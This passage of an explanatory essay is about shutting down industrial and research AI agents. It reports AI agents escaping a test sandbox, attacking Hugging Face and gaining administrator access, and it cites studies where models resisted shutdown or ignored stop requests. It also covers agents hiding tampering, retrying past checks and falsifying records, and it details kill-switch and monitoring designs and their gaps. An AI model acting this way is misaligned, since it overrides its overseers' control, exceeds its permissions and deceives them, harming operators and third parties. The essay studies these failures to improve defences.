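The manifesto is voluntary. Its lead author works for XMPro, a company that sells software for industrial agents, and the companion article notes that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily the Consortium's. The manifesto's strongest claim is that agents built to the ten laws are safe enough for limited autonomy because safety is "structurally guaranteed, not probabilistically predicted". Part of this guarantee is that the same plant state always produces the same validated action. That helps investigators reconstruct an accident, but it also means the validator can repeat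 the same error, as it would by approving 88 °C for the tank with the scaled jacket on every attempt.

The manifesto also recommends that the platform running the agents manage their safety boundaries, instead of each agent managing its own. This is better than trusting every agent to restrain itself, but a faulty or compromised platform could then disable the override. The switch to manual control should therefore be in the plant's own control system, as it is for a self-learning controller.

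## OpenAI's research agents in 2026: stopping software that runs on many servers

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack didn't involve a factory, but it matters for factories because the language model behind an industrial agent often runs on its supplier's servers, which may be in another country. A plant can stop its own machines and close its own write paths, but its stop points don't reach those servers, so ending the agent depends partly on the supplier. OpenAI has published dates that show how long it took to end its agents' activity in July, and it has since built new stops.

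### From the first alert to the last copy

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran them in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, but the isolation failed. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so they were rogue agents in the sense used here. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

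| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to the test | Nothing. On-call staff advised that the test could go on |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found signs of an intrusion in it | That service. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face | Nothing |
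| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | The running tests, and then the test itself everywhere |
| 23 July | | All known work with that family of models |
| 25 July | | All training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff found one more version from the same family, in light use | That version |

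OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the attack began, but they stopped the test 23 days after that alert, a week after the attack ended. A lack of alarms was therefore at most part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

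The test asked agents to break into computers, so staff probably expected activity that looked hostile. Operators at Texas City had similarly come to expect the high-level alarm, so it no longer warned them of danger.

The restart on 7 July also resembles the Saudi plant's restart after its first unexplained shutdown. OpenAI did better, since it found the intrusion and repaired the weakness that allowed it. But it then let the same kind of agents resume the same kind of test, and on 8 July they reached the internet again by another route.

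After deciding to stop the agents on 20 July, OpenAI needed another nine days to find the last version of the model, although it owned the servers and knew what it was looking for. A manufacturer that rents models from several suppliers might not have a list of where they run.

The July agents differed from those a factory would normally buy. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the main model was a research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. That may be right, but even without those guardrails, someone received an alert in June and let the test continue.

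### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI changed the rule for that decision in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

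OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring a reason to let the test continue. On 27 June, someone would have needed a reason to stop it. A 30-minute rule would have required Claymore's manager to shut down while he was still asking about the fire on Piper Alpha.

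Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent can keep working for an hour after the system first picks up its behaviour:

30 minutes to issue the alert + 30 minutes to judge it = 60 minutes

That may be quick enough for a training run. But in the reactor example, the pressure climbs from the alarm to the automatic trip in only 20 minutes. A plant therefore can't rely on such a rule to prevent a physical accident, but the rule could limit how many plants a misbehaving agent affects.

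OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had reached the internet about three days before the breach. But OpenAI was assessing its own system and already knew what had happened. A page also might not have led to a stop, since the staff who investigated an alert in June saw no need for one.

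OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output. False alarms also take up staff time. If the system watched 200,000 sessions a day and wrongly raised the highest alert in one of every 10,000, staff would get 20 false pages a day and, at 30 minutes each, spend ten hours on them. They could raise the threshold for an alert, but then they would miss more real cases. OpenAI can tolerate some unnecessary pauses because a paused training run harms nobody, but a chemical plant has less freedom to pause whenever its staff are unsure.

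A second incident, on 20 September, showed that the decision to stop a run can still go wrong. An agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, although it was not supposed to have access to the live internet. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the relevant request, and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later. Staff stopped the run roughly two and a half hours later.

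Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives OpenAI's explanation for the delay. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, they were confused about whether it should have been stopped at all. The run had both an automatic and a manual stop, and staff seem to have been slower to use the manual one because they expected the automatic one to work. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they exceeded the limit by about two hours.

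Afterwards OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI had said in its August report that it was working on a way to end tests automatically if paged staff do not respond. This would work like the switch a robot technician holds, which stops the arm when the technician lets go.

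### How Control Room withdraws permission

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* covers every research job that draws output from a model, including training, testing and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. Registration links the job to an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.
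2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on its chips.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and the engine produces nothing.

The job's program may keep running and sending requests, but it gets no more answers. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the engines because many teams write research jobs and keep changing them, while the engines share a small number of uniform code paths. Putting the check there also means that the stop does not depend on the job's program, an advantage it shares with a robot's safety relay.

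OpenAI says a job can make progress for at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*. The delay occurs because engines handle so many requests that they cache recent permissions and reuse them for a short time instead of checking each request afresh. A stopped job can therefore continue until its last permission expires. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

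A 35-second delay matters more when many agents are running. An agent that acts every five seconds can take seven more actions before it stops, and 700 such agents can take 4,900. In the September incident, though, the delay would hardly have mattered, because about 165 minutes passed between the agent's request and the end of the run. Control Room would have helped mainly by letting the monitoring system stop the job without waiting for a person.

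If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject all requests until it works again. Engineers call this failing closed, and it resembles the emergency stop circuit in which a cut wire stops the robot. The drawback is that one fault in Control Room can halt research across the company. At the time of the announcement, this protection covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining jobs within days.

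Control Room is still software, and it protects only against jobs whose requests go through engines that check for permission. OpenAI keeps searching for engines that bypass it. The search is necessary because the July agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator rights in parts of it. The technical report advises companies to assume that models may attack the systems that control them. An agent that could alter Control Room's records might keep its permission, just as an intruder who changes a safety controller's program can disable a networked emergency stop.

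A switch closer to the chips could provide a second way to stop the software. TechRadar reported in 2025 that OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, wanted real-time kill switches built into clusters of AI computers. Such a switch might still work after an intruder had taken over the software above it, depending on how engineers connected it.

There is little evidence so far that Control Room is reliable. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or stopped jobs by mistake. The company also has not shown that Control Room alone would have prevented the earlier incidents.

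### What continues after the model stops

For a factory, the most important limit is that Control Room covers only OpenAI's internal research. The models that OpenAI sells run on a separate system, which has its own means of taking a model out of service. A manufacturer whose scheduling agent uses one of these models can't assume that the 35-second figure applies to it. Taking a model out of service could also affect every customer who uses it, so the supplier may hesitate to do so over one plant's problem.

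Withdrawing model output doesn't undo a command the agent has already sent, such as the 120 °C setting in the heated tank's PLC. Any ordinary program the agent has written and started can also keep running, because it no longer needs the model. For example, a script that the agent had set up to send new production targets every morning would still send them after the supplier had stopped the agent.

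The July incident left many such remains. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. A day earlier, agents using a different model had found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the first group would not have prevented this, because the second group needed only what the first had left. After stopping a rogue agent, a plant therefore has to check for new accounts, scheduled tasks and changed settings before it lets another agent use the same systems.

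The agent may also resume on another model. Some companies configure their software to switch to a second supplier when the first doesn't respond, which is sensible during an ordinary outage. The same feature could restart an agent that the first supplier had stopped on purpose, with its goals, files and passwords unchanged. The plant can prevent this by automatically suspending the agent's accounts when the supplier refuses to serve it.

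OpenAI also can't stop copies of models on computers it doesn't control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own machines. A thief who copied a closed model could do the same. This may be why OpenAI locked down the files of the July models as well as stopping the work that used them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the broader point that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not stop them.

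| Action | Who can take it | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop a research job in Control Room | OpenAI's staff or monitoring system | The job's own program, and anything it has already started |
| Take a commercial model out of service | The supplier | The customer's agent, if it can switch to another model |
| Suspend the agent's accounts | The customer | The agent, through any account the customer has overlooked |
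| Delete a downloaded model | Whoever runs that copy | Every other copy |

### Official advice and shutdown orders

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre addressed part of this problem in August 2026 guidance reported by Gulf News. Emergency controls may have to cut an agent off from the infrastructure that runs its model. A customer can do this by blocking traffic to the supplier, without waiting for the supplier to act.

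The advice is sound but hard to apply in a hurry. If the plant's alarm summaries come from the same supplier, blocking the connection also cuts those off when operators may want them, so staff need to know beforehand which connections they can close safely. The guidance is voluntary, so a plant can connect an agent without this preparation.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives within days of OpenAI's disclosure. According to a news report republished by Lieu's office, the bill would let officials order AI companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. The Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer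 did not intend. The bill is still pending in the House.

The best argument for the bill is that a company may be reluctant to stop a profitable model when most of the damage harms other people. The bill would give a federal department the kind of authority over AI companies that Piper Alpha's manager lacked over Claymore.

This power would not have helped during the attack on Hugging Face. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, so officials would not have known which company to send an order to. Once OpenAI knew, it began stopping the tests without being ordered to. The power would matter more in a long-running incident, or if a company refused to act.

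Officials would also have to decide what counts as loss of control. An agent that misreads a work order and overheats a tank has done something risky that its developer did not intend, but ordering the model shut down for every customer would be an extreme response. If hundreds of factories used the model, a shutdown could stop production at plants where nothing was wrong. It might even create hazards at plants that relied on the model during a process they couldn't safely interrupt. An order limited to particular agents or kinds of use would disrupt fewer plants, but officials would need detailed information to write one.

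Some of that information could come from compulsory incident reports. An opinion piece on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office supports proposals that would require companies to report incidents to a federal department within seven days and give the department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. If such a rule had covered the intrusion that OpenAI found on 5 July, a report would have been due by 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The legal definition of an incident would determine whether a company had to report an intrusion that seemed confined to its own test systems.

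OpenAI told lawmakers in a letter that it is building automated shutdown capabilities, but it left out the attack log they had asked for, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. Representative Greg Casar criticised the omission and accused the company of not taking such incidents seriously enough. Without logs, outsiders have to rely largely on the company's own account of when its staff could have stopped the agents.

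The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed with a way to stop them. This requirement could complement a power to order a stop, since an order is of little use if the company has no quick way to carry it out.

### Rehearsing the stop

A stand-down drill, in which a company stops its own agents, would test the people as well as the software. The organisers could start a harmless agent, trigger a top-priority alert without warning the staff on duty, and record when the staff acknowledge it, when they decide to stop the agent, and when the agent's last action takes effect. The organisers could then check whether any of the agent's programs or accounts still work. In the September incident, which provided similar measurements by accident, OpenAI's staff acknowledged an alert within minutes but took hours to act on it.

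A few successful drills would be weak evidence that a stop works reliably. As with drills for operators' responses to alarms, a company would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one stop in ten fails. Quarterly drills would take more than seven years to reach 29, and weekly drills about seven months. Weekly drills are feasible for a small test job but would be disruptive if each one halted a major training run.

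A manufacturer could run a similar test with its supplier. On a quiet night shift, the crew would ask the supplier to stop an agent and time the response. They would then suspend the agent's accounts themselves and run the plant without it. The test might reveal problems before a real emergency, such as nobody at the supplier answering the phone at 3 a.m. or the morning schedule failing to arrive.

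The harmless agent in such a drill stops when its permission ends, so the drill shows little about whether the stop would work on an agent that tries to keep running. Testing that would require a model that looks for ways around the stop. The July incident began with a similar test, so the company would have to isolate the model well enough that a failed stop does no harm.

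## One harmful command followed from a software agent to a machine

A stand-down drill tests one way of stopping an agent, but a harmful command may have to pass many stop points before it reaches a machine. Consider a hypothetical factory that paints steel cabinets and bakes them in a gas-fired oven. A software agent sets the oven's temperature for each batch. The supplier of a new paint recommends 350 °F (177 °C), but the agent overlooks the unit and sends 350 to an oven that works in Celsius.

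At 350 °C the paint would char, and some common paint solvents would ignite without a spark. The mistake is plausible, because a real manual for ovens of this kind, Global Finishing Solutions' *Batch Oven Owner's Manual* (2026), contains a similar one. It requires operators to cool the oven below 200 °F (45 °C) before a normal shutdown, but 200 °F is 93 °C.

### The nine stop points

The air in this oven warms by 5 °C a minute at full heat. The PLC rejects set points above 200 °C, an alarm sounds when the air reaches 210 °C, and a hard-wired trip shuts off the gas at 230 °C. The table lists the stop points in the order the command, or the heat it causes, reaches them.

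| Stop point | Who or what acts | How fast | What it halts | Can the agent's software reach it? | What it shares with the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model output | The model, or a filter on its output | Seconds | The command, before it leaves the agent | Yes, the model is part of the agent | The paint supplier's data sheet |
| Credentials | The login server | Under a second | Actions outside the agent's permissions | Only through another account | The login server |
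| Twin check | A simulation and fixed rules | About a minute | The request | It may influence the input data | The recipe database and the oven's thermometer |
| Human approval | The shift engineer | Minutes | The request | It writes the explanation she reads | The data sheet and the twin's result |
| Network gateway | A program on the plant network | Under a second | Unapproved or out-of-range values | Only with administrator access | The login server and the recipe database |
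| PLC limit | The oven's PLC | Under a second | Set points above 200 °C | Only with engineering access | The PLC and the recipe database |
| Operator alarm | The oven operator | Minutes after the air reaches 210 °C | The burner | Perhaps, if it summarises alarms | The PLC and the oven's thermometer |
| Hard-wired over-temperature trip | A relay with its own sensor | Seconds after the air reaches 230 °C | The gas supply | No | The maintenance staff |
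| Power isolation | A person at the main switch | Minutes | The electrical equipment, perhaps including the exhaust fan | No | The operator who answers the alarm |

The model itself may detect the error, because 350 °C is an odd temperature for paint. If it doesn't, checking the agent's credentials won't stop the command, since the agent has permission to set this oven's temperature. The twin should predict burnt paint if its data on the new paint are right.

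The engineer could catch the error without a computer by checking the oven's nameplate. The City of Seattle fire code, for example, requires ovens that handle solvents to have a nameplate giving the solvent, the amount per batch, the operating temperature and the purge time, which is how long air must flush the oven before ignition. Software can't edit a metal plate, but the engineer has to go and look at it, and she may trust the agent's request instead. Harvard's JOLT Digest describes a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a guide robot that had already malfunctioned, even though a safe route was clearly marked.

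The gateway and the PLC should each reject the value of 350, since they only have to compare it with a maximum. If neither does, the air rises from 177 °C to 210 °C in about seven minutes and the alarm sounds. The operator then has four minutes before the trip acts, so little time that a safety analyst might not count the alarm as a safeguard.

The trip closes the gas valves whatever the PLC is doing. Heraeus describes a similar cut-out in a manual for its heating ovens. It is electrically independent of the temperature control and disconnects the heater completely. According to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2019), the 2019 edition of NFPA 86, the US fire-safety standard for ovens and furnaces, added a clause that requires safety sensors and final elements to be independent of the operating ones. If a PLC carries out the safety functions, the plant must restrict access to their logic.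 L&L Special Furnace's *NFPA 86 Guidelines for Industrial Ovens and Furnaces* adds that nobody should be able to bypass a safety device electrically or mechanically.

Power isolation comes last in the table, but as in a paint booth, the main switch may also stop the fan that clears solvent vapour. According to the oven maker Grieve (2018), US workplace rules require a separately powered exhaust fan on ovens that contain flammable solvents, so whether the fan stops depends on which switch someone opens. NFPA 86 also requires cooling systems critical to safe operation to keep running after a safety shutdown or power failure. On this oven, the operator should normally shut off the fuel first, leave the fans on, and isolate the power once the oven has cooled.

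If the vapour still explodes, relief panels in an oven like the one from Global Finishing Solutions release the pressure, as long as no pallets are stacked within 914 mm of the panels.

### One in 100,000 or one in 100

Five of these stop points could each reject or correct a dangerous temperature after the agent has sent it and before the trip acts: the twin check, the engineer, the gateway, the PLC limit and the operator's alarm. Suppose each misses one case in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss the same command is:

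0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that the twin, the gateway, the PLC and the alarm all take their limits from the recipe database, and that the engineer's screen shows the same figures. A clerk adds the new paint and copies 350 from the data sheet as its maximum temperature. All five stop points now treat 350 °C as normal. If some shared cause of this kind is present for 1% of harmful commands, the chance becomes:

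0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01, or 1 in 100

The beta factor describes the same effect for duplicate channels in a reactor's trip system. Better stop points would hardly help here. If each of the five missed only one case in a hundred, the chance of all five missing independently would fall to 1 in 10 billion, but the total chance that all five miss would stay at 1 in 100. It would help more if a technician set the PLC's maximum from the oven's nameplate and kept it out of the recipe database.

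The hard-wired trip doesn't use the database either. If it fails once in 100 demands, it reduces the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. For an agent that sends one harmful temperature a month, the differences are large:

| Assumption | Average time between overheated batches |
| --- | --- |
| Five independent stop points, no trip | About 8,300 years |
| Five stop points with a 1% shared cause, no trip | About 8 years |
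| The same five with the trip | About 830 years |

The 1% is an assumption, and a plant would probably struggle to measure it. But engineers can look for shared causes one at a time by checking what each stop point reads, who maintains it and which account can change it.

### An agent that keeps trying

These figures are calculated as if chance decided whether a stop point catches each harmful command. But a stop point that misses one case in ten may miss certain kinds of case every time, and an agent that varies its requests can find them. Even an agent that isn't hostile may do this. If its task is to finish the batch by four o'clock and the gateway rejects its first request, it may try another way.

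If every attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance, the agent would need 100,000 attempts on average. Suppose instead that it can see which stop point rejected each attempt, and that it keeps whatever got it past the earlier ones. It then collects nine rejections on average at each of the five stop points:

5 × 9 rejections + 1 success = 46 attempts

It is like opening a combination lock that clicks whenever one dial is right.

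The July attack on Hugging Face involved a search of this kind. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from five days. Most attempts failed, but the agents gained administrator access to internal and production systems, so the number of failed attempts would have been a poor measure of how well the defences were holding.

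An agent can also avoid most of the stop points. Suppose it emails the night operator and asks him to type 350 into the oven's panel by hand. This bypasses the twin, the engineer and the gateway, leaving the operator's judgement, the PLC limit, the alarm and the trip. The oven is therefore only as safe as its least protected route, and the plant gains little by adding a sixth check to the most protected one. The trip is valuable partly because it is on every route to an overheated oven.

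Bypassing the trip for a few hours a year adds little to its average probability of failure, but an agent that can read the maintenance calendar could send its command during those hours.

But searching leaves evidence. If the plant applies the same limit as for the twin's validator and suspends the agent at its tenth rejection, the agent's chance of getting past all five stop points before then is just under 1%. That is far higher than 1 in 100,000 but much lower than if the agent could keep trying. The limit works only if someone counts rejections across every route and the agent can't open a second account. It also doesn't help against an agent that waits until it expects to succeed before trying.

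### Harms that the trip does not sense

An agent could do a lot of damage without overheating anything. Suppose it bakes the cabinets at 165 °C instead of 177 °C. The paint looks fine but may peel months later. The PLC limit, the alarm and the trip are all set for higher temperatures, so none of them would activate. The twin could respond if it models how the paint cures, and the engineer could if she knows the paint. Otherwise the plant depends on a quality test, such as rubbing a sample with solvent. If the factory paints 400 cabinets a day and the first complaint arrives after 30 working days, it will have painted 12,000 cabinets that may peel. A daily test would limit this to about 400.

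The agent might also schedule too many wet cabinets with the oven at the correct temperature of 177 °C. Their solvent could then form an explosive mixture with the air, and an oven with only a temperature trip would not respond. One design that NFPA 86 covers has a controller that measures the vapour and acts by the time it reaches half the lowest concentration that can burn. If a normal load produces 20% of that lowest concentration, a triple load would produce about 60%, and the controller would respond.

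Falsified records are harder to stop. The agent could bake a batch at 165 °C and record 177 °C, and no device on the oven would react, because nothing dangerous has happened to the oven. Credentials that let the agent read the log but not write to it can help. A recorder with its own sensor would also expose the difference if somebody compared the two records. An agent might make such an entry without planning to deceive. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk by forecasters and sceptics of rapid AI progress, gives the example of an AI system that fails to book a flight and then lies that it has done so, and suggests that such failures may still happen in 2029.

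If many plants use the same agent, they may all receive the same mistake. Suppose a supplier updates the agent overnight and 200 factories get a command for 350 °C in the morning. Even if the software stop points all let it through, each oven's trip acts separately. With a failure rate of one in 100 demands, the chance that all 200 trips work is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

On average, two ovens would overheat. The other 198 would shut down safely, but their factories would all lose a batch on the same morning. The supplier could do more than any single plant by taking the model out of service, which is the commercial equivalent of stopping a research job in Control Room.

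The agent might also cause harm outside the plant, for example by sending customers' drawings to a stranger or breaking into another company's computers. The oven's stop points can't prevent this. The remaining stop points are the model's own refusal, its credentials, a gateway that checks outgoing traffic, and the supplier. CISA and its partners encourage plants to push data out of the OT network so that an AI system can use it without lasting access to the network. This protects the oven but not customers or other companies. The supplier's stop can still work after the agent's actions have spread. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the July agents reached Hugging Face's network while the models continued to run on OpenAI's servers.

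### Containing an agent without trusting it

The over-temperature trip works in the same way whether the agent is careless, hijacked or scheming. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a general case for defences outside the model. It argues that whether an action is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender will use it for marketing or fraud, so most of the protection has to come from email filters and browsers. The same is true of the oven, where 350 is right in Fahrenheit but wrong in Celsius. A limit in the PLC catches the error whatever the agent meant.

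They oppose solving this by giving the model much more information and access, because that would violate the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access it needs. They also expect organisations to test AI in less important jobs before trusting it with consequential ones. If a robot broke traffic laws while hurrying to fetch paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They see deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and better AI also helps them detect it.

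Their argument also relies on commercial incentives. They predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying, citing self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has outlasted less careful rivals. They accept that regulation is needed when companies can pass the cost of accidents to others. They also concede that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, which is one reason they favour decentralisation.

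Industrial suppliers describe similar layers. In Help Net Security's *How AI agents reshape industrial automation and risk management*, Michael Metzler of Siemens recommends guardrails, several layers of security, and an orchestrating program that activates and deactivates agents. This is a vendor's view, and a capable agent might reach the orchestrating program, since it is also software.

### Why a capable agent might resist

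Other researchers doubt that outside controls will hold against a sufficiently capable agent, a difficulty they call the shutdown problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, in which the task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

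The central argument doesn't need an instinct for survival. An agent can't finish the batch if someone stops it, so avoiding the stop helps it finish. Suppose finishing is worth 1 to the agent and being stopped is worth 0. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 30% chance that someone presses it. If it interferes, the chance falls to 10%:

leave the button alone: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

interfere: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

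Thornley proves a more general result from six assumptions about the agent's preferences and choices. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

By the same reasoning, an agent might hide its tampering or wait. If operators would stop an agent they saw tampering, the agent does better to behave well until they can no longer stop it. After the July attack, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asked whether a smarter version of the agents would have hidden the evidence or resisted being turned off. The possibility that an agent is waiting is the strongest objection to trusting it because of a good record in less important jobs, since a reliable agent would have the same record.

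An agent can also become expensive to stop, whether or not it plans to. Suppose the oven's agent gradually takes over the factory's schedule, paint orders and alarm summaries, so that stopping it would cost £50,000 in lost production. If managers see a 2% chance that it is about to cause £1 million of damage, the expected damage is £20,000, which is less than the cost of stopping it, so they will probably leave it running. Managers can create this problem by giving a useful program more and more work.

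According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is affecting jobs slowly, but argues that its emergent capabilities make it different from earlier technologies. Because a new model may have new abilities, a factory's year of good results with one model may reveal little about the model that replaces it.

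### What the experiments found

Some current models interfere with attempts to stop them. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested thirteen models on simple tasks in more than 100,000 trials. Several sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, and some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

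Thorstad questions how much such results show. In the main experiment he examines, by Schlatter and colleagues, the models had to solve maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining more clearly how to shut down.

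Thorstad objects that this was one task, that continuing did no significant harm, and that the persistent problem lay mostly with one model. He is right that clear instructions matter, but so does their placement. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A factory would naturally put a rule about stopping in the system prompt.

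He also challenges the theory by arguing that a request to stop gives the agent new information. Suppose continuing is worth 1 if all is well and −10 if something is badly wrong, while stopping is worth 0. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that something is badly wrong, continuing is worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. If an urgent request raises that chance to 20%, continuing is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the agent should stop. This is a good answer for an agent that gives enough weight to the damage and believes the operator, but it doesn't help with one that dismisses the request as a mistake.

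Thorstad writes only about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He accepts that the experiments give some support to the weaker claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. A burnt-out paint shop is a much smaller harm, and the weaker claim is enough to justify precautions by the people who run it.

One proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects that this reduces performance. In a simple game where pressing a button gives an agent time to collect more coins, such an agent would press it only about half the time. The lower performance might be acceptable for an agent that only sets oven temperatures.

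A broader experiment has since answered part of the complaint about narrow evidence. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents working on software tasks and observed how models responded. They tested seven recent models on 150 recordings, with six different requests at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine.

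| Type of task | Requests not followed, all models | Highest rate for one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing bugs | 0.8% | 3.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Command-line tasks | 3.6% | 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |
| Sessions with real developers | 1.4% | 6.1% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |

In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model confirmed that the request was genuine. On the other tasks, the models mostly kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor looking only for refusals would have missed most cases. Some models seemed to treat the request as a deadline. After a warning about its budget, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

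Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without signatures. On command-line tasks, the failure rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some models had the opposite weakness and obeyed false stop requests hidden in files. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 such requests, while Qwen stopped for none. Plant operators who want an agent to stop when asked also need a way to verify who is asking, because a line of text in a maintenance file could otherwise halt the paint shop.

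This experiment measured responses to a request to stop, not resistance to a forced stop. Once the plant has suspended an agent's account, an agent that ignores "stop now" can't send the oven another temperature unless it has some other access. The oven's operators should therefore block the agent's commands to the oven before asking it to stop.

The two camps disagree less about today's agents than their reputations suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both camps agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help manage the risks. The forecasters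 agree for weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

For the paint shop, the disagreement matters little for the over-temperature trip, which an agent can't alter unless a person physically makes the change inside the cabinet. It matters much more for the records, quality settings and outgoing traffic, which the plant protects mostly with other software and with people who read what the agent has written.
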